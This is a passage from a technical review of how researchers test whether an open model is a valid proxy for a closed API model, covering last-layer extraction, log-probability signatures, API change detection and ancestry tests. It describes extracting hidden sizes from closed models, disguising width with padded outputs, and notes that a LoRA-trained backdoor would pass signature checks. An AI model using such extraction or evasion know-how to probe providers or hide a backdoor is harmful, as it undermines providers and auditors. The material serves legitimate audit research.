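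This partly answers the earlier question about precision. A researcher can run the proxy with the same logit format as GPT-4.1, which removes one small source of differences. But the format of the logits doesn't reveal how many bits the provider uses to store the weights, because a model with 4-bit weights can still compute its logits in BF16.

### How much a matching hidden size is worth

Developers choose hidden sizes from a small set of round numbers, partly because these run efficiently on their hardware, so unrelated models of similar size often match. For example, a target with a hidden size of 4,096 would match a LLaMA 7B proxy, but it would also match Pythia-6.9B, which a different organisation trained separately with a different tokenizer, as well as Llama 3.1-8B and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

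Two models with the same hidden size can still differ in the rest of their architecture, as the two gpt-oss models do in their number of layers. Other details can help distinguish models. For instance, testing for LayerNorm would separate Pythia-6.9B from LLaMA 7B, but it would not separate LLaMA 7B from the many other models that use RMSNorm.

A mismatch is much more informative than a match, because two models with different hidden sizes cannot have identical architectures. But the researcher has to run the same measurement on the open model instead of looking up its hidden size. Someone who measured 757 for a closed copy of GPT-2 Small and looked up 768 for the open one would wrongly conclude that they were different models.

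A provider can also make a model look wider than it is. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden size of 1,024 by adding extra columns to its last layer and feeding them random noise, which had little effect on its predictions. Faulty outputs can also inflate the measured width, so a target that measures wider than the proxy may not actually be wider. Neither padding nor faulty outputs can explain a narrower measurement, but using too few prompts, or prompts that are too similar, could.

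Even a real mismatch is evidence only that the two models have different architectures. They may still share mechanisms, since Sun and Toneva found that Pythia models of very different sizes work in similar ways on one task.

### What a recovered last layer would add

A researcher who had the target's full outputs could also recover its final hidden vectors. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model's log-odds for enough tokens are a linear transformation of its final hidden vector. In the toy model, prompt A gives log-odds of 2 for "yes" against "no" and 2 for "no" against "maybe". The first value equals the first coordinate of the hidden vector z, and the other equals twice z's second coordinate, so z is (2, 1). An outsider who doesn't know the token vectors still has the pair (2, 2),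 which is z in unknown coordinates.

A researcher could then test whether a linear map relates the proxy's final vectors to the target's. This amounts to comparing the models' outputs, because the final vector in unknown coordinates contains exactly the same information as the full output. A good fit would therefore be further evidence that the models behave alike, but not direct evidence that they are similar internally.

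The last layer could add new information, because it shows how the model arranges its whole vocabulary. If a target and a proxy have the same tokenizer, a researcher can fit a matrix that maps one model's token vectors to the other's as closely as possible. The researcher doesn't need to know G, because the fitted matrix absorbs it. A good fit is also unlikely to arise by chance. A random matrix of the same size would explain only about 1.4% of the variation in gpt-oss's last layer, because 2,880 directions are a small fraction of the 201,088 that its vocabulary allows.

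But models can arrive at similar arrangements by learning from similar text. Finlayson and colleagues took 100 rankings of tokens from a Pythia 70M model and checked how far down each list another model's last layer could reproduce the order. An untrained layer always failed before the 100th token. The last layer of a second Pythia 70M, trained from scratch on a version of the same text that still contained duplicates, got past about the 370th token in half the cases. The two models' last layers therefore had much more in common than chance would explain, even though the models were trained separately. Similarity between a target and a proxy would be evidence of common ancestry only if it exceeded what separately trained models show.

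A recovered last layer could also help identify the target's glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo found that the last-layer vectors of unused tokens point in nearly the same direction. Vectors that are nearly equal usually stay close together after multiplication by G, so the cluster should still be visible. A researcher could then compare the target's unused tokens with the proxy's across the whole vocabulary, instead of asking the target to repeat suspicious strings one at a time. The comparison would provide evidence about training data, but nobody has yet tried it on a closed model.

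### The layers below

The last layer makes up only about 0.5% of gpt-oss-120b, and Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend their method to the layers below it. The method works because the last layer is linear, so adding two hidden vectors adds their logits. The layers below contain nonlinear steps. A simple one replaces negative numbers with 0, so it turns inputs of 1 and −1, which add up to 0, into outputs of 1 and 0, which add up to 1. Adding inputs therefore no longer adds their outputs, and we can't learn anything about the weights on the other side of such a step by counting independent rows.

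Two models could therefore have the same last layer and still compute their answers differently. This can easily happen within one product line, because a developer can retrain the layers below and leave the last layer unchanged.

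## Matching log-probability signatures

A researcher can test whether a closed model has the same last layer as an open one without extracting the closed model's layer. The open model's last layer is public, and it limits which log-probabilities a model with that layer can produce. Finlayson and colleagues, who proposed the test in a 2024 paper, call these limits the model's signature.

### The linear signature

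In the five-token toy model, "maybe", "no" and "sure" have the vectors (1, −1), (1, 1) and (1, 2). Going from "maybe" to "no" adds (0, 2), and going from "no" to "sure" adds half of that, (0, 1). The log-odds therefore obey the same rule on every prompt:

log P(no) − log P(maybe) = 2 × [log P(sure) − log P(no)]

On prompts A, B and C, both sides equal 2, −2 and 0. The other two tokens give a second rule:

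log P(yes) − log P(sure) = log P(no) − log P(never)

A model with a different arrangement of token vectors will break at least one of these rules on almost any prompt.

In a small example with three tokens and a hidden size of 1, each prompt gives two log-odds, which can be plotted as a point on a plane. The hidden vector is a single number, and changing it moves the point along a straight line through the origin. Another model's points lie on a different line, which meets the first only at the origin. In a real model, the line becomes a subspace with as many dimensions as the hidden size. For gpt-oss, with 201,088 tokens and a hidden size of 2,880, this leaves about 198,000 independent constraints on the log-odds, so an unrelated model has no realistic chance of satisfying them all by accident.

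To check every rule at once, the researcher looks for the hidden vector z and the constant C that come closest to reproducing the target's output with the open model's last layer U:

residual = min over z and C of ‖log p − (U z − C)‖

Yang and Wu (2024), in *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, count a residual as a match if it is below a small allowance for rounding error. Finlayson and colleagues tried the same kind of check on an output from Pythia 70M after 120,000 training steps. The output fitted the last layer from that step, but not the last layers from the saved checkpoints just before and after it.

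### The elliptical signature

The linear signature is easy to fake, because anyone with enough of a model's outputs can find the subspace and adjust another model's outputs to lie in it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a second constraint that is much harder to fake.

It comes from the rescaling step just before the last layer, which gives every hidden vector the same length. The toy model has lacked this step so far. Suppose that it now rescales every vector to length √5, so that z can be (2, 1) or (1, 2) but not (1, −1). The possible vectors form a circle. Now plot the log-odds of "yes" against "no" on the horizontal axis (x) and those of "no" against "maybe" on the vertical axis (y). As before, these equal z's first coordinate and twice its second, so the last layer stretches the circle into an ellipse twice as tall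 as it is wide:

x² + (y/2)² = 5

Prompt A gives the point (2, 2), which is on the ellipse because 4 + 1 = 5. The vector (1, −1) would give the point (1, −2), where the sum is 2, so that output would pass the linear check but fail the elliptical one. In a real model the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid with thousands of dimensions, but the check is the same. The researcher works back from the log-probabilities to the vector that the rescaling step produced and compares its length with the model's fixed length.

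Finlayson and colleagues tested this on outputs from Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss. The models have different vocabularies, so they used the tokens common to all of them to map each model's outputs into the others' subspaces, changing the probabilities of those tokens as little as possible. This gave every output the linear signature of the model under test, so only the ellipsoid could identify the true source. Each output was always closest to the ellipsoid of the model that produced it, by several orders of magnitude. The test also cleanly separated the second-to-last saved checkpoint of Olmo 2 from the final version.

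"Several orders of magnitude" is the ratio of a real difference to a rounding error, so it doesn't measure how different the models are. If the true source's outputs lie a millionth away from its ellipsoid and a nearly identical model's outputs lie a thousandth away, the ratio is a thousand, though both distances are tiny.

### The cost of reconstructing an ellipsoid

Five points determine an ellipse in a plane. For a model with hidden size d, an outsider needs about d(d + 3)/2 outputs to determine its ellipse. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the cost of obtaining these outputs at OpenAI's September 2025 prices, for an API that lets users read any token's log-probability using logit bias.

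| Model | Hidden size | Outputs needed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | at most 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, at GPT-4 Turbo's price | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

The outsider then has to fit the ellipsoid, which takes time proportional to the sixth power of the model's hidden size. A model with a hidden size of 8,192 would take about a billion times as long as one with 256, the largest size that Finlayson and colleagues timed. They estimate by extrapolation that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on 64 processors, but warn that this figure is only a rough guide. They recovered and checked the ellipsoid of only one language model, which has a million parameters and a hidden size of 64.

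Someone comparing a target with an open proxy can avoid this cost by computing the ellipsoid from the proxy's published weights. However, the test needs many log-probabilities for a single prompt, and the target's API may return too few. With gpt-oss as the proxy, 2,881 are enough to solve for z and C. The elliptical check is then whether z has the proxy's fixed length, and each further log-probability provides a linear check. A top-20 list is far too short, because for almost any twenty values there is a hidden vector that reproduces them. The list could still rule out the proxy if every such vector were longer than the fixed length, but with thousands of coordinates to adjust, a short enough vector will usually exist.

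### What a match or a mismatch says about a proxy

If a target passed both checks, it would have the same final rescaling and last layer as the proxy, apart from a possible change of coordinates. Training determines those values, so the obvious explanation would be common ancestry.

The layers below the last one could still differ, for example after LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices to add to them. Developers often add these only to the attention layers, which leaves the last layer and both signatures unchanged, however much the model's behaviour changes. A backdoor trained into the attention layers this way would not show up in either check. Quantisation usually leaves the last layer unchanged too, so a 4-bit copy should also pass.

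A mismatch is even less informative about mechanisms. Two neighbouring checkpoints of Olmo 2 presumably answer almost every question in almost the same way, yet they fail the test. A target will nearly always fail it, whether or not it shares the proxy's circuits. If Claude's outputs were available in full and did not fit Llama's signature, a researcher would learn only that Claude is not a Llama model with an unchanged last layer. This would not be evidence against Dadfar's claim about introspective language.

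Yang and Wu propose a looser test that covers some fine-tuned descendants with a modified last layer. They count how many dimensions the suspect model's outputs add to the original model's subspace. An unrelated model with Gemma's hidden size of 2,048 would add about 2,048, whereas a rank-16 LoRA update to the last layer can add at most 16. Full fine-tuning has no such limit.

Looser resemblances between outputs may not be specific to one model. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) studied relations between prompts instead of tokens, such as row C being the sum of rows A and B in the toy table. They found that these relations, which hold approximately in real models, are consistent across different language models, even when the continuations being scored are random tokens. Finding the proxy's prompt relations in the target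 would therefore be evidence of a similarity in behaviour that many models share, and would give little reason to infer common ancestry.

### Detecting a change in the target

Sensitivity to small differences is more useful for comparing a target with an earlier version of itself. Suppose a researcher measures in March how well the proxy predicts the target's answers, and in May how well it predicts the effect of deleting sentences from the prompt. If the provider changed the target in April, the two results describe different models, and the researcher has no evidence that both hold for the same version. To apply the March result to the new version, the researcher would need a separate argument that the change didn't affect it.

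With full outputs, the linear signature would also indicate what kind of change had occurred, as Finlayson and colleagues pointed out in 2024.

| Outputs for the same prompts | Linear signature | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Different | Same | New hidden prompt, or training that left the last layer alone |
| Different | Changed in a few directions | LoRA update that includes the last layer |
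| Different | Changed throughout | Full fine-tuning or a new model |

A few log-probabilities are enough to detect a change in the model behind an API. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and request one token of output with its top log-probabilities. These fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because the server processes each request alongside others. They therefore repeat the request, average each token's log-probability within each of two periods, and take the mean absolute difference between the two periods' averages across tokens. To test whether chance could explain the difference, they shuffle the responses between the periods many times and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much.

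Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 290 altered versions of five open models. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test that compares scores on algebra questions and 0.670 for one that compares samples of generated text. The 95% intervals for the first two overlap, so tracking may not be more accurate than the algebra test, but it is much cheaper. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring costs $0.14 a year with log-probabilities, $332 with algebra questions and $146 with text samples. Tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA fine-tuning was harder for all three methods to detect because it changes the weights much less.

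They then monitored 189 commercial endpoints (each a model as served by one provider) for over four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. No provider confirmed any of them. To avoid false alarms, they flagged only large shifts, so they may have missed updates as small as those in the benchmark. They found no changes in 19 OpenAI endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of observation. If changes occur independently at a constant rate, this suggests fewer than about one large change per endpoint every two years. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so a proxy accessed through an API may change too. Running downloaded weights locally avoids this problem.

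An alarm can go off whether the provider has replaced the model or only moved it to different hardware. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers also adjust temperatures, repetition penalties and hidden prompts. Since one step of fine-tuning can trigger an alarm, an alarm is no evidence that the target's mechanism has changed. The researcher should repeat a sample of the earlier measurements. If the results agree within their margin of error, there is some support for applying the earlier conclusions to the new version.

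### Where providers withhold log-probabilities

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) offers a substitute that uses only generated text. At temperature 0, a model normally gives the same first token every time, and a small change to the weights rarely alters it. The method searches for "border inputs", prompts where the top two tokens are so nearly tied that the reply varies anyway. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two replies disappears. On a similar benchmark, the method reached an AUC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year.

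In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the border inputs revealed eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. This is better evidence than the 37 unconfirmed changes, but one confirmed case can't show how many of the other alarms were correct.

Border inputs work only if the user can set the temperature at or near 0 and see the first token the model generates. Recent Claude models and GPT-6 Astra do not allow such a low temperature, and hidden reasoning conceals the first token. The method therefore fails on the same leading models that withhold log-probabilities. These models do undergo unannounced changes. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16%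 of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

For these models the researcher has to count repeated answers instead. If a change moves the probability of "yes" from 50% to 55%, the researcher needs about 1,600 replies from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The researcher has to collect the earlier replies at the start of the study because nobody can collect them once the model has changed.

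## Testing for common ancestry from generated text

Tests that need only generated text work with any API, including those for Claude and GPT-6 Astra. Some are for recognising a known model, and others are for finding out whether one model descends from another's weights. Neither kind quite fits a proxy and its target, which are usually separate products and, if they are related, are more often siblings than parent and child.

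### Recognising a known model

*One Sequence Is Enough* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes model equality testing, a method by Gao, Liang and Guestrin in which the researcher sends the same requests to an API and a reference model and compares the distributions of their replies. This can reveal whether a provider that advertises Llama really serves it. It is little help in judging an open proxy for a closed model, because given enough replies, two different models will fail the test whether or not they share an ancestor.

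Meng and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise 51 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, from a list of numbers. They asked each model in Chinese, Japanese or English for 294 integers between 1 and 355, chosen on instinct and without tools. Language models are bad at choosing at random, and each has its own pattern of frequent numbers and typical jumps from one number to the next. The classifier named the right model for 92.7% of 756 test answers when given one list, and 97.4% of the time when given five lists from the same model.

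The classifier's mistakes are more relevant to ancestry. In 37 of the 55 errors on single lists (67%), it picked another model by the right developer. If the errors had been spread evenly over the other 50 models, only about 6% would have done so. When the classifier was given four or five lists, all its errors were between models by the same developer. Models from one company therefore choose numbers in similar ways, but shared weights, shared training data or similar training methods could each explain that.

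The classifier also attributes every list to one of its 51 models. These do not include gpt-oss, Gemma or Llama, so it would misattribute a list from any of them. Meng and colleagues did not control system prompts or reasoning settings, so the effect of changing them is unknown.

### Shared wrong answers

In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) propose a test of descent that needs log-probabilities from the open model but only text from the closed one. The test uses multiple-choice questions that the open model gets wrong. Right answers reveal little about ancestry because most capable models give them, but a model may have inherited a wrong answer that unrelated models rarely choose.

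The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the open model 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions with four options each. Ask each question four times, rotating the options so that each appears once as A, B, C and D.
2. Keep a question if the open model picks the same wrong option at least three times out of four and gives it, on average, at least as high a log-probability as the best alternative. Drop the question if an unrelated background model picks that option more than once.
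3. Rank the remaining questions by how strongly the open model prefers the wrong option, with a deduction if the background model also tends to pick it. Keep the top 40.
4. Ask the target these 40 questions in all four orders. The score is the share of the 160 replies that give the open model's wrong option.

Suppose the right answer to a question is "copper" and the open model picks "zinc" wherever it appears in the list. A target that picks "zinc" in three of the four orders adds three matches to its score. A target that guesses at random would score about 25%.

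The choice of questions makes a large difference. Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with its chat version on 32 of 40 random questions and with Qwen3 1.7B, which Zhang and colleagues class as unrelated, on 21. On 40 selected questions, the figures were 39 and 10.

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on seven groups of eight open models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Each group had a pretrained model, its chat version and six variants, which included fine-tuned, merged and quantised models. The researchers set the threshold so that Stemma would match at most 1% of the 672 unrelated pairs. At that threshold, it recognised 86 of the 98 related pairs, or 88%. The 88% covers all kinds of variants, so Stemma may do better or worse on quantised models alone.

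A second benchmark ran each of the seven chat models in 11 other ways, with new system prompts, retrieved documents, instructions to reason step by step, and settings that ranged from no sampling to a temperature of 1.2. Stemma recognised 157 of 168 related pairs, again with at most 1% of unrelated pairs matching, so a hidden system prompt alone is unlikely to defeat the test. The benchmark left out the fine-tuned variants, so it doesn't show how well Stemma works when a model has both been fine-tuned and given a new prompt.

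These rates may not hold for a leading closed model. A strong target answers most exam questions correctly, so it could score low even if it had inherited much else from the open model's weights. Hidden reasoning may also correct an inherited mistake before the target replies. Zhang and colleagues limited replies to 16 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning even when they asked for it.

A strong target could also match an unrelated model because some MMLU questions have errors in the answer key. If gpt-oss-120b and an unrelated closed model both answer such a question correctly, and the background model does not, Stemma would count this as a shared mistake. The default background model, Phi-3.5-mini, is much weaker than gpt-oss-120b, so this could happen often. Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of background model made little difference, but they tried only three small ones.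 A researcher whose target is a leading model should use several background models of similar ability.

### Traces of the training order

A language model memorizes text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether one model descends from another. Developers normally shuffle their training text at random, so how well an independently trained model has memorized each passage should be unrelated to where that passage came in the first model's training.

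The researcher takes many passages xᵢ from the open model's training data and notes the training step tᵢ at which each one occurred. The next step is to find out how probable each passage is under the target. Some passages are easy for any model to predict, so the researcher subtracts the log-probability under an unrelated reference model. The score is the rank correlation ρ between this difference and the training order:

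score = ρ( log p_target(xᵢ) − log p_reference(xᵢ), tᵢ )

Suppose there were only four passages, and the difference rose steadily from the earliest to the latest. Only one of the 24 possible orders matches perfectly, so the p-value would be 1/24, or about 0.04. Real correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but over hundreds of thousands of passages, even correlations this small are very unlikely to arise by chance.

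The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the target does not depend on the order of the open model's training data. It is valid for any data that the developer shuffled. Two models that learned from the same documents in independently shuffled orders should therefore not match. The p-value is not the probability that the models are unrelated. It also does not measure how closely they are related, because a researcher can make it smaller just by testing more passages.

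Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models derived from Pythia and OLMo, and 38 had p-values below 0.01. Fine-tuning had badly damaged the other three, which predicted ordinary text much worse than the models they came from. To check for false matches, they tested the 29 Pythia derivatives against the training order of a different Pythia run. The lowest p-value was 0.014, and in 29 tests chance alone would produce one that low about a third of the time. None of six other unrelated models had a p-value below 0.1. They did not test quantised models or new system prompts.

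The test also revealed a probable error in a developer's documentation. Pythia comes in two versions, one trained on the full Pile and one on a copy without duplicate documents. The 2.8-billion-parameter model labelled as the deduplicated version matched the training order of the full-Pile version, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

Researchers can't run the test for most proxies, because it requires the open model's training data in the order it was used. They have this for Pythia and OLMo, but not for Llama, Qwen, Gemma or gpt-oss. The test also works best if the target's API gives the log-probabilities of passages the user supplies. If the API returns only generated text, the researcher can send the start of each passage and check whether the target continues it with the right token. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this with OLMo 7B itself as the target, which is the easiest possible case.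 They used 3 million passages, sampled one token for each, and got a p-value of 0.00016.

Testing a commercial model would cost an estimated $179 at GPT-4.1 mini's May 2025 prices, but it would take 56 million requests. A chat model may also answer the start of a passage as if it were a message, instead of continuing the passage.

### Error rates in other hands

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LLMPrint, which also uses the open model's weights to build its prompts. For each of 300 pairs of words, a search finds a prompt that makes the open model slightly more likely to start its reply with one word than with the other. The researcher then checks whether the target has the same preferences. With text alone, this takes 100 replies per prompt, or 30,000 in total. If the API returns the top 20 log-probabilities, one reply per prompt is enough,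 so the test would be practical on GPT-4.1.

Hu and colleagues tried LLMPrint on 463 fine-tuned and 230 quantised variants of five open models. From text alone, it recognised 87% to 96% of the fine-tuned variants and 81% to 98% of the quantised ones, depending on the original model. It wrongly matched at most 1.5% of the variants of other models. It also worked on variants of gpt-oss-20b. As with the training-order test, the variants it missed had usually lost much of their general ability.

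LLMPrint did much worse when Zhang and colleagues ran it on Stemma's benchmark, with an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. They had used only 100 word pairs and a fifth of the usual search steps to save computing time, so this is not a fair estimate of the full method. Still, the gap is large enough that a researcher should not assume a published error rate will hold for other models and prompt formats.

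Prompt format had an even clearer effect on a simpler test by Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena. The test measures how often two models predict the same next token on ordinary prompts, then compares this rate with the agreement between unrelated models. Zhang and colleagues left out the comparison and used the agreement rate itself as the score. When every model received raw text, the test recognised 82% of related pairs at a false-match rate of 1%. When each model received prompts in its usual format, which was a chat template for most of them, the test recognised only 19%. Users of closed chat models usually can't avoid the template.

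LLMmap, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, sends a model eight questions and compares its replies with those of known models. It did badly as a test of descent in both re-runs. Hu and colleagues, using Llama 3 8B as the open model, found that LLMmap recognised 79% of fine-tuned variants and wrongly matched 8% of unrelated models. For quantised models, it recognised 33% and wrongly matched 56%, which is worse than guessing. These results don't show that LLMmap fails at its intended purpose of identifying known models.

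| Test | Related pairs | Unrelated pairs | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs matched | Requests to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stemma | 98 | 672 | 88% | at most 1% | 160, plus up to 600 to choose a prompt format |
| LLMPrint, from text | 693 | variants of the other open models | 81–98% | 0–1.5% | 30,000 |
| Training order, with log-probabilities | 41 | 35 | 93% at p < 0.01 | none | 100,000 to 5 million |
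| Next-token agreement, raw text | 98 | 672 | 82% | at most 1% | 5,000 |
| Next-token agreement, usual formats | 98 | 672 | 19% | at most 1% | 5,000 |
| LLMmap, usual formats | 98 | 672 | 10% | at most 1% | 8 |

The first three rows come from the people who designed the tests, and the last three come from Zhang and colleagues, who compared rival methods with their own. In both cases, the people who reported the favourable results had an interest in them.

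### Other causes of a match

Models can resemble each other because they were trained on the same public text. Kuditipudi and colleagues demonstrated this by using the test by Nikolic and colleagues to compare Pythia 1.4B with a Pythia model of the same size trained separately on the same data with duplicates removed. The two models' agreement score was 0.80, higher than the 0.77 between Pythia 1.4B and one of its fine-tuned descendants. Ten control models from other families scored between 0.49 and 0.65. Judged against those controls, the two Pythia models would count as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001. But the controls were too different from Pythia to show how much agreement shared data alone produces.

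Distillation could produce a match too, because a student learns to give its teacher's answers, including the wrong ones. Stemma's benchmark contains six distilled models, but each started from the weights of its group's original model and then learned from a different teacher, so Zhang and colleagues count them as related. These models help test whether distillation hides common ancestry, but not whether it can create a false match. Testing that would require training a student from other weights on the open model's outputs and running the tests on it. None of the experiments on Stemma, LLMPrint or the training-order test did this.

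The exact p-value of the training-order test does not rule out distillation. The test assumes that an unrelated target is independent of the open model's training order, but a student's training text comes from a model that depends on that order. Kuditipudi and colleagues showed that such text can carry a trace of the order. They compared three copies of OLMo 2 7B trained on the same final 1% of the training data in different orders. Given 640 tokens written by one copy, they could usually tell which order it had seen (median p = 0.0014). A student trained on billions of such tokens might retain some of that trace.

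An open model used as a proxy for a closed one may have been distilled from it. Google DeepMind has not ruled this out for Gemma 3, nor has OpenAI for gpt-oss, so a match between either model and its developer's closed models could be due to distillation rather than common ancestry.

Web text written by other models causes a more diffuse form of the same problem. If many web pages contain replies from ChatGPT, two developers who train on those pages may both produce models that repeat ChatGPT's mistakes. A background model trained before such pages were common would not repeat them, so the mistakes would wrongly look distinctive. Background models should therefore be about as recent as the target.

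A model's statements about its own identity are the weakest evidence. GLM-5's statements that it was GLM turned out to be right, but such statements can come from the prompt. If the user supplies no system message, the standard chat template for Qwen 2.5 adds one stating that the model is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. A provider can put any other name there, and one system prompt in Stemma's second benchmark identified the models as Stephen Hawking. A model may also have learned another assistant's name from conversations in its training data. A target's claim to be ChatGPT suggests at most that some of its training text came from ChatGPT.

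### When the proxy and the target are siblings

All of these tests treat the open model as a possible ancestor of the closed one. This suits a company that suspects someone of copying its model, but GPT-4o cannot descend from gpt-oss, which OpenAI released later. If the two are related, OpenAI may have trained both from the same unreleased weights. Or it may have trained them separately with similar data and methods, in which case they would be related only loosely, without a common ancestor.

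Stemma's benchmark includes some evidence on siblings that share weights. When the open model was a chat version, Stemma recognised 42 of 49 related models. Some of these, such as Qwen 2.5's coding model, appear to come from the same pretrained weights as the chat version rather than from the chat version itself. These siblings separated only after pretraining, but a developer could split an open and a closed model much earlier. Nobody has measured how well Stemma works after trillions of tokens of separate training.

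There is more evidence on siblings that their developers trained separately:

| Models | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen3 1.7B, with their variants | Stemma | at most 6 of 96 pairs match |
| Pythia 1.4B with and without duplicates in its data | Next-token agreement | match |
| The same two Pythia models | Training order | no match |
| Pythia models of different sizes, trained on the same data in the same order | Training order | match |
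| Different models by one developer | Integer lists | confused more often than chance predicts |

The figure for Qwen is an upper limit. The threshold allowed at most six false matches among all 672 unrelated pairs, and 96 of those pairs combine models from different Qwen groups. Even if all six false matches were among these 96 pairs, Stemma would have correctly classified 94% of the 96 as unrelated. Stemma therefore seems to detect shared weights and not just a shared developer, at least for small Qwen models.

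The test can falsely suggest common ancestry when models share the order of their training data but not their weights. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia matched the training order it shares with the smaller Pythia models, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁴. The 1.4-billion-parameter model matched the same order, but the larger model cannot be a fine-tuned copy of it. If a company trains an open and a closed model on the same data in the same shuffled order, the test will link them even if each started from its own random weights.

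Someone comparing gpt-oss with GPT-4.1 could run Stemma on GPT-4.1, several other OpenAI models, and equally capable models from other companies. If GPT-4.1 scored far above all the others, common ancestry would become more plausible, though distillation would remain possible. If all the OpenAI models scored equally high, shared data or methods would explain the result at least as well as common ancestry. A low score would be hard to interpret, because separate training may have erased the inherited mistakes.

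A model can retain a trace of its training order through much further training. Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order of OLMo 7B's first pass through its data, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰, after the model had trained on another 544 billion tokens. If OpenAI had trained gpt-oss and GPT-4.1 from the same weights, both might therefore retain a trace of the order of the data from before they separated. OpenAI could run this test internally. Kuditipudi and colleagues also suggest that a developer could publish the order of some data it is willing to disclose, such as Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could run the test.

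## What common ancestry says about shared mechanisms

Suppose OpenAI ran the training-order test and reported that gpt-oss and GPT-4.1 come from the same trained weights. An explanation of some behaviour of gpt-oss might still not hold for GPT-4.1, because each model would have been trained separately after the two split. Researchers can use open models whose history and internals they know to study how much of a mechanism survives such training.

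### The same heads before and after fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studies a task in which a model is told what each of seven boxes contains ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q…") and then completes "Box F contains the". The paper identifies a circuit of 72 attention heads that performs this task in Llama-7B. Some heads find the right object's position in the list, others pass that position on, and a last group uses it to retrieve the object.

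They then tested the same 72 heads in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B. In each model, they replaced each remaining head's output with its average, so that those heads no longer carried information about the prompt.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
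| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, full fine-tuning | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored at most 1%. Each group of heads also had the same function in all four models. When Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of the object-fetching heads from Goat or FLoat into Llama, Llama's accuracy rose to the level of the fine-tuned model. The copied outputs needed no translation, unlike the vectors in the earlier example with the matrix A. Fine-tuning must therefore have left the models' coordinates nearly unchanged, whereas separately trained models have no such common coordinates.

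Vicuna and Goat are siblings, as gpt-oss and GPT-4.1 would be in the imagined case. A fresh search for the circuit in Goat found 175 heads, which roughly include the original 72. Someone who studied Goat as a proxy for Vicuna would have described about 100 heads that Goat's arithmetic training added to the circuit and that Vicuna hardly needs. Only the part of the circuit that both models inherited carries over from Goat to Vicuna.

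The test behind these numbers removed only attention heads and left the rest of every layer running, so it could not detect changes there. The circuit and the whole model could also have similar accuracy while answering different questions correctly. Prakash and colleagues studied one task in one small family of models, and they caution that more tasks and models are needed to establish whether the result is typical. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) cites a later, compatible finding by Wang and colleagues that fine-tuning kept a circuit's components but changed the connections between them.

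### Old features with new triggers

A model learns to look things up in a list during pretraining, but safety researchers more often ask about behaviours that developers add afterwards, such as refusing harmful requests. Much of the evidence on these behaviours comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large dictionary of feature directions and rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. If a dictionary learned from a base model (one that has had only pretraining) also fits the chat version, the chat version probably still uses the base model's features.

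In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. When they applied these to the chat versions reading chat text, the reconstructions were 7–8% worse, with about 5% due to the chat text and only 2–3% to the chat model. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports a similar result for Dream 7B, except in the deepest layer tested. Dream 7B writes by filling in masked words instead of predicting the next one. But dictionaries from the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma fail on its chat version, whose weights are unusually far from the base model's.

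The chat models use the base models' features in different situations. Galichin and colleagues compared base and chat activations for the same words and found that, on the 13–17% of tokens where the two differed most, only 10–50% of the active features were the same.

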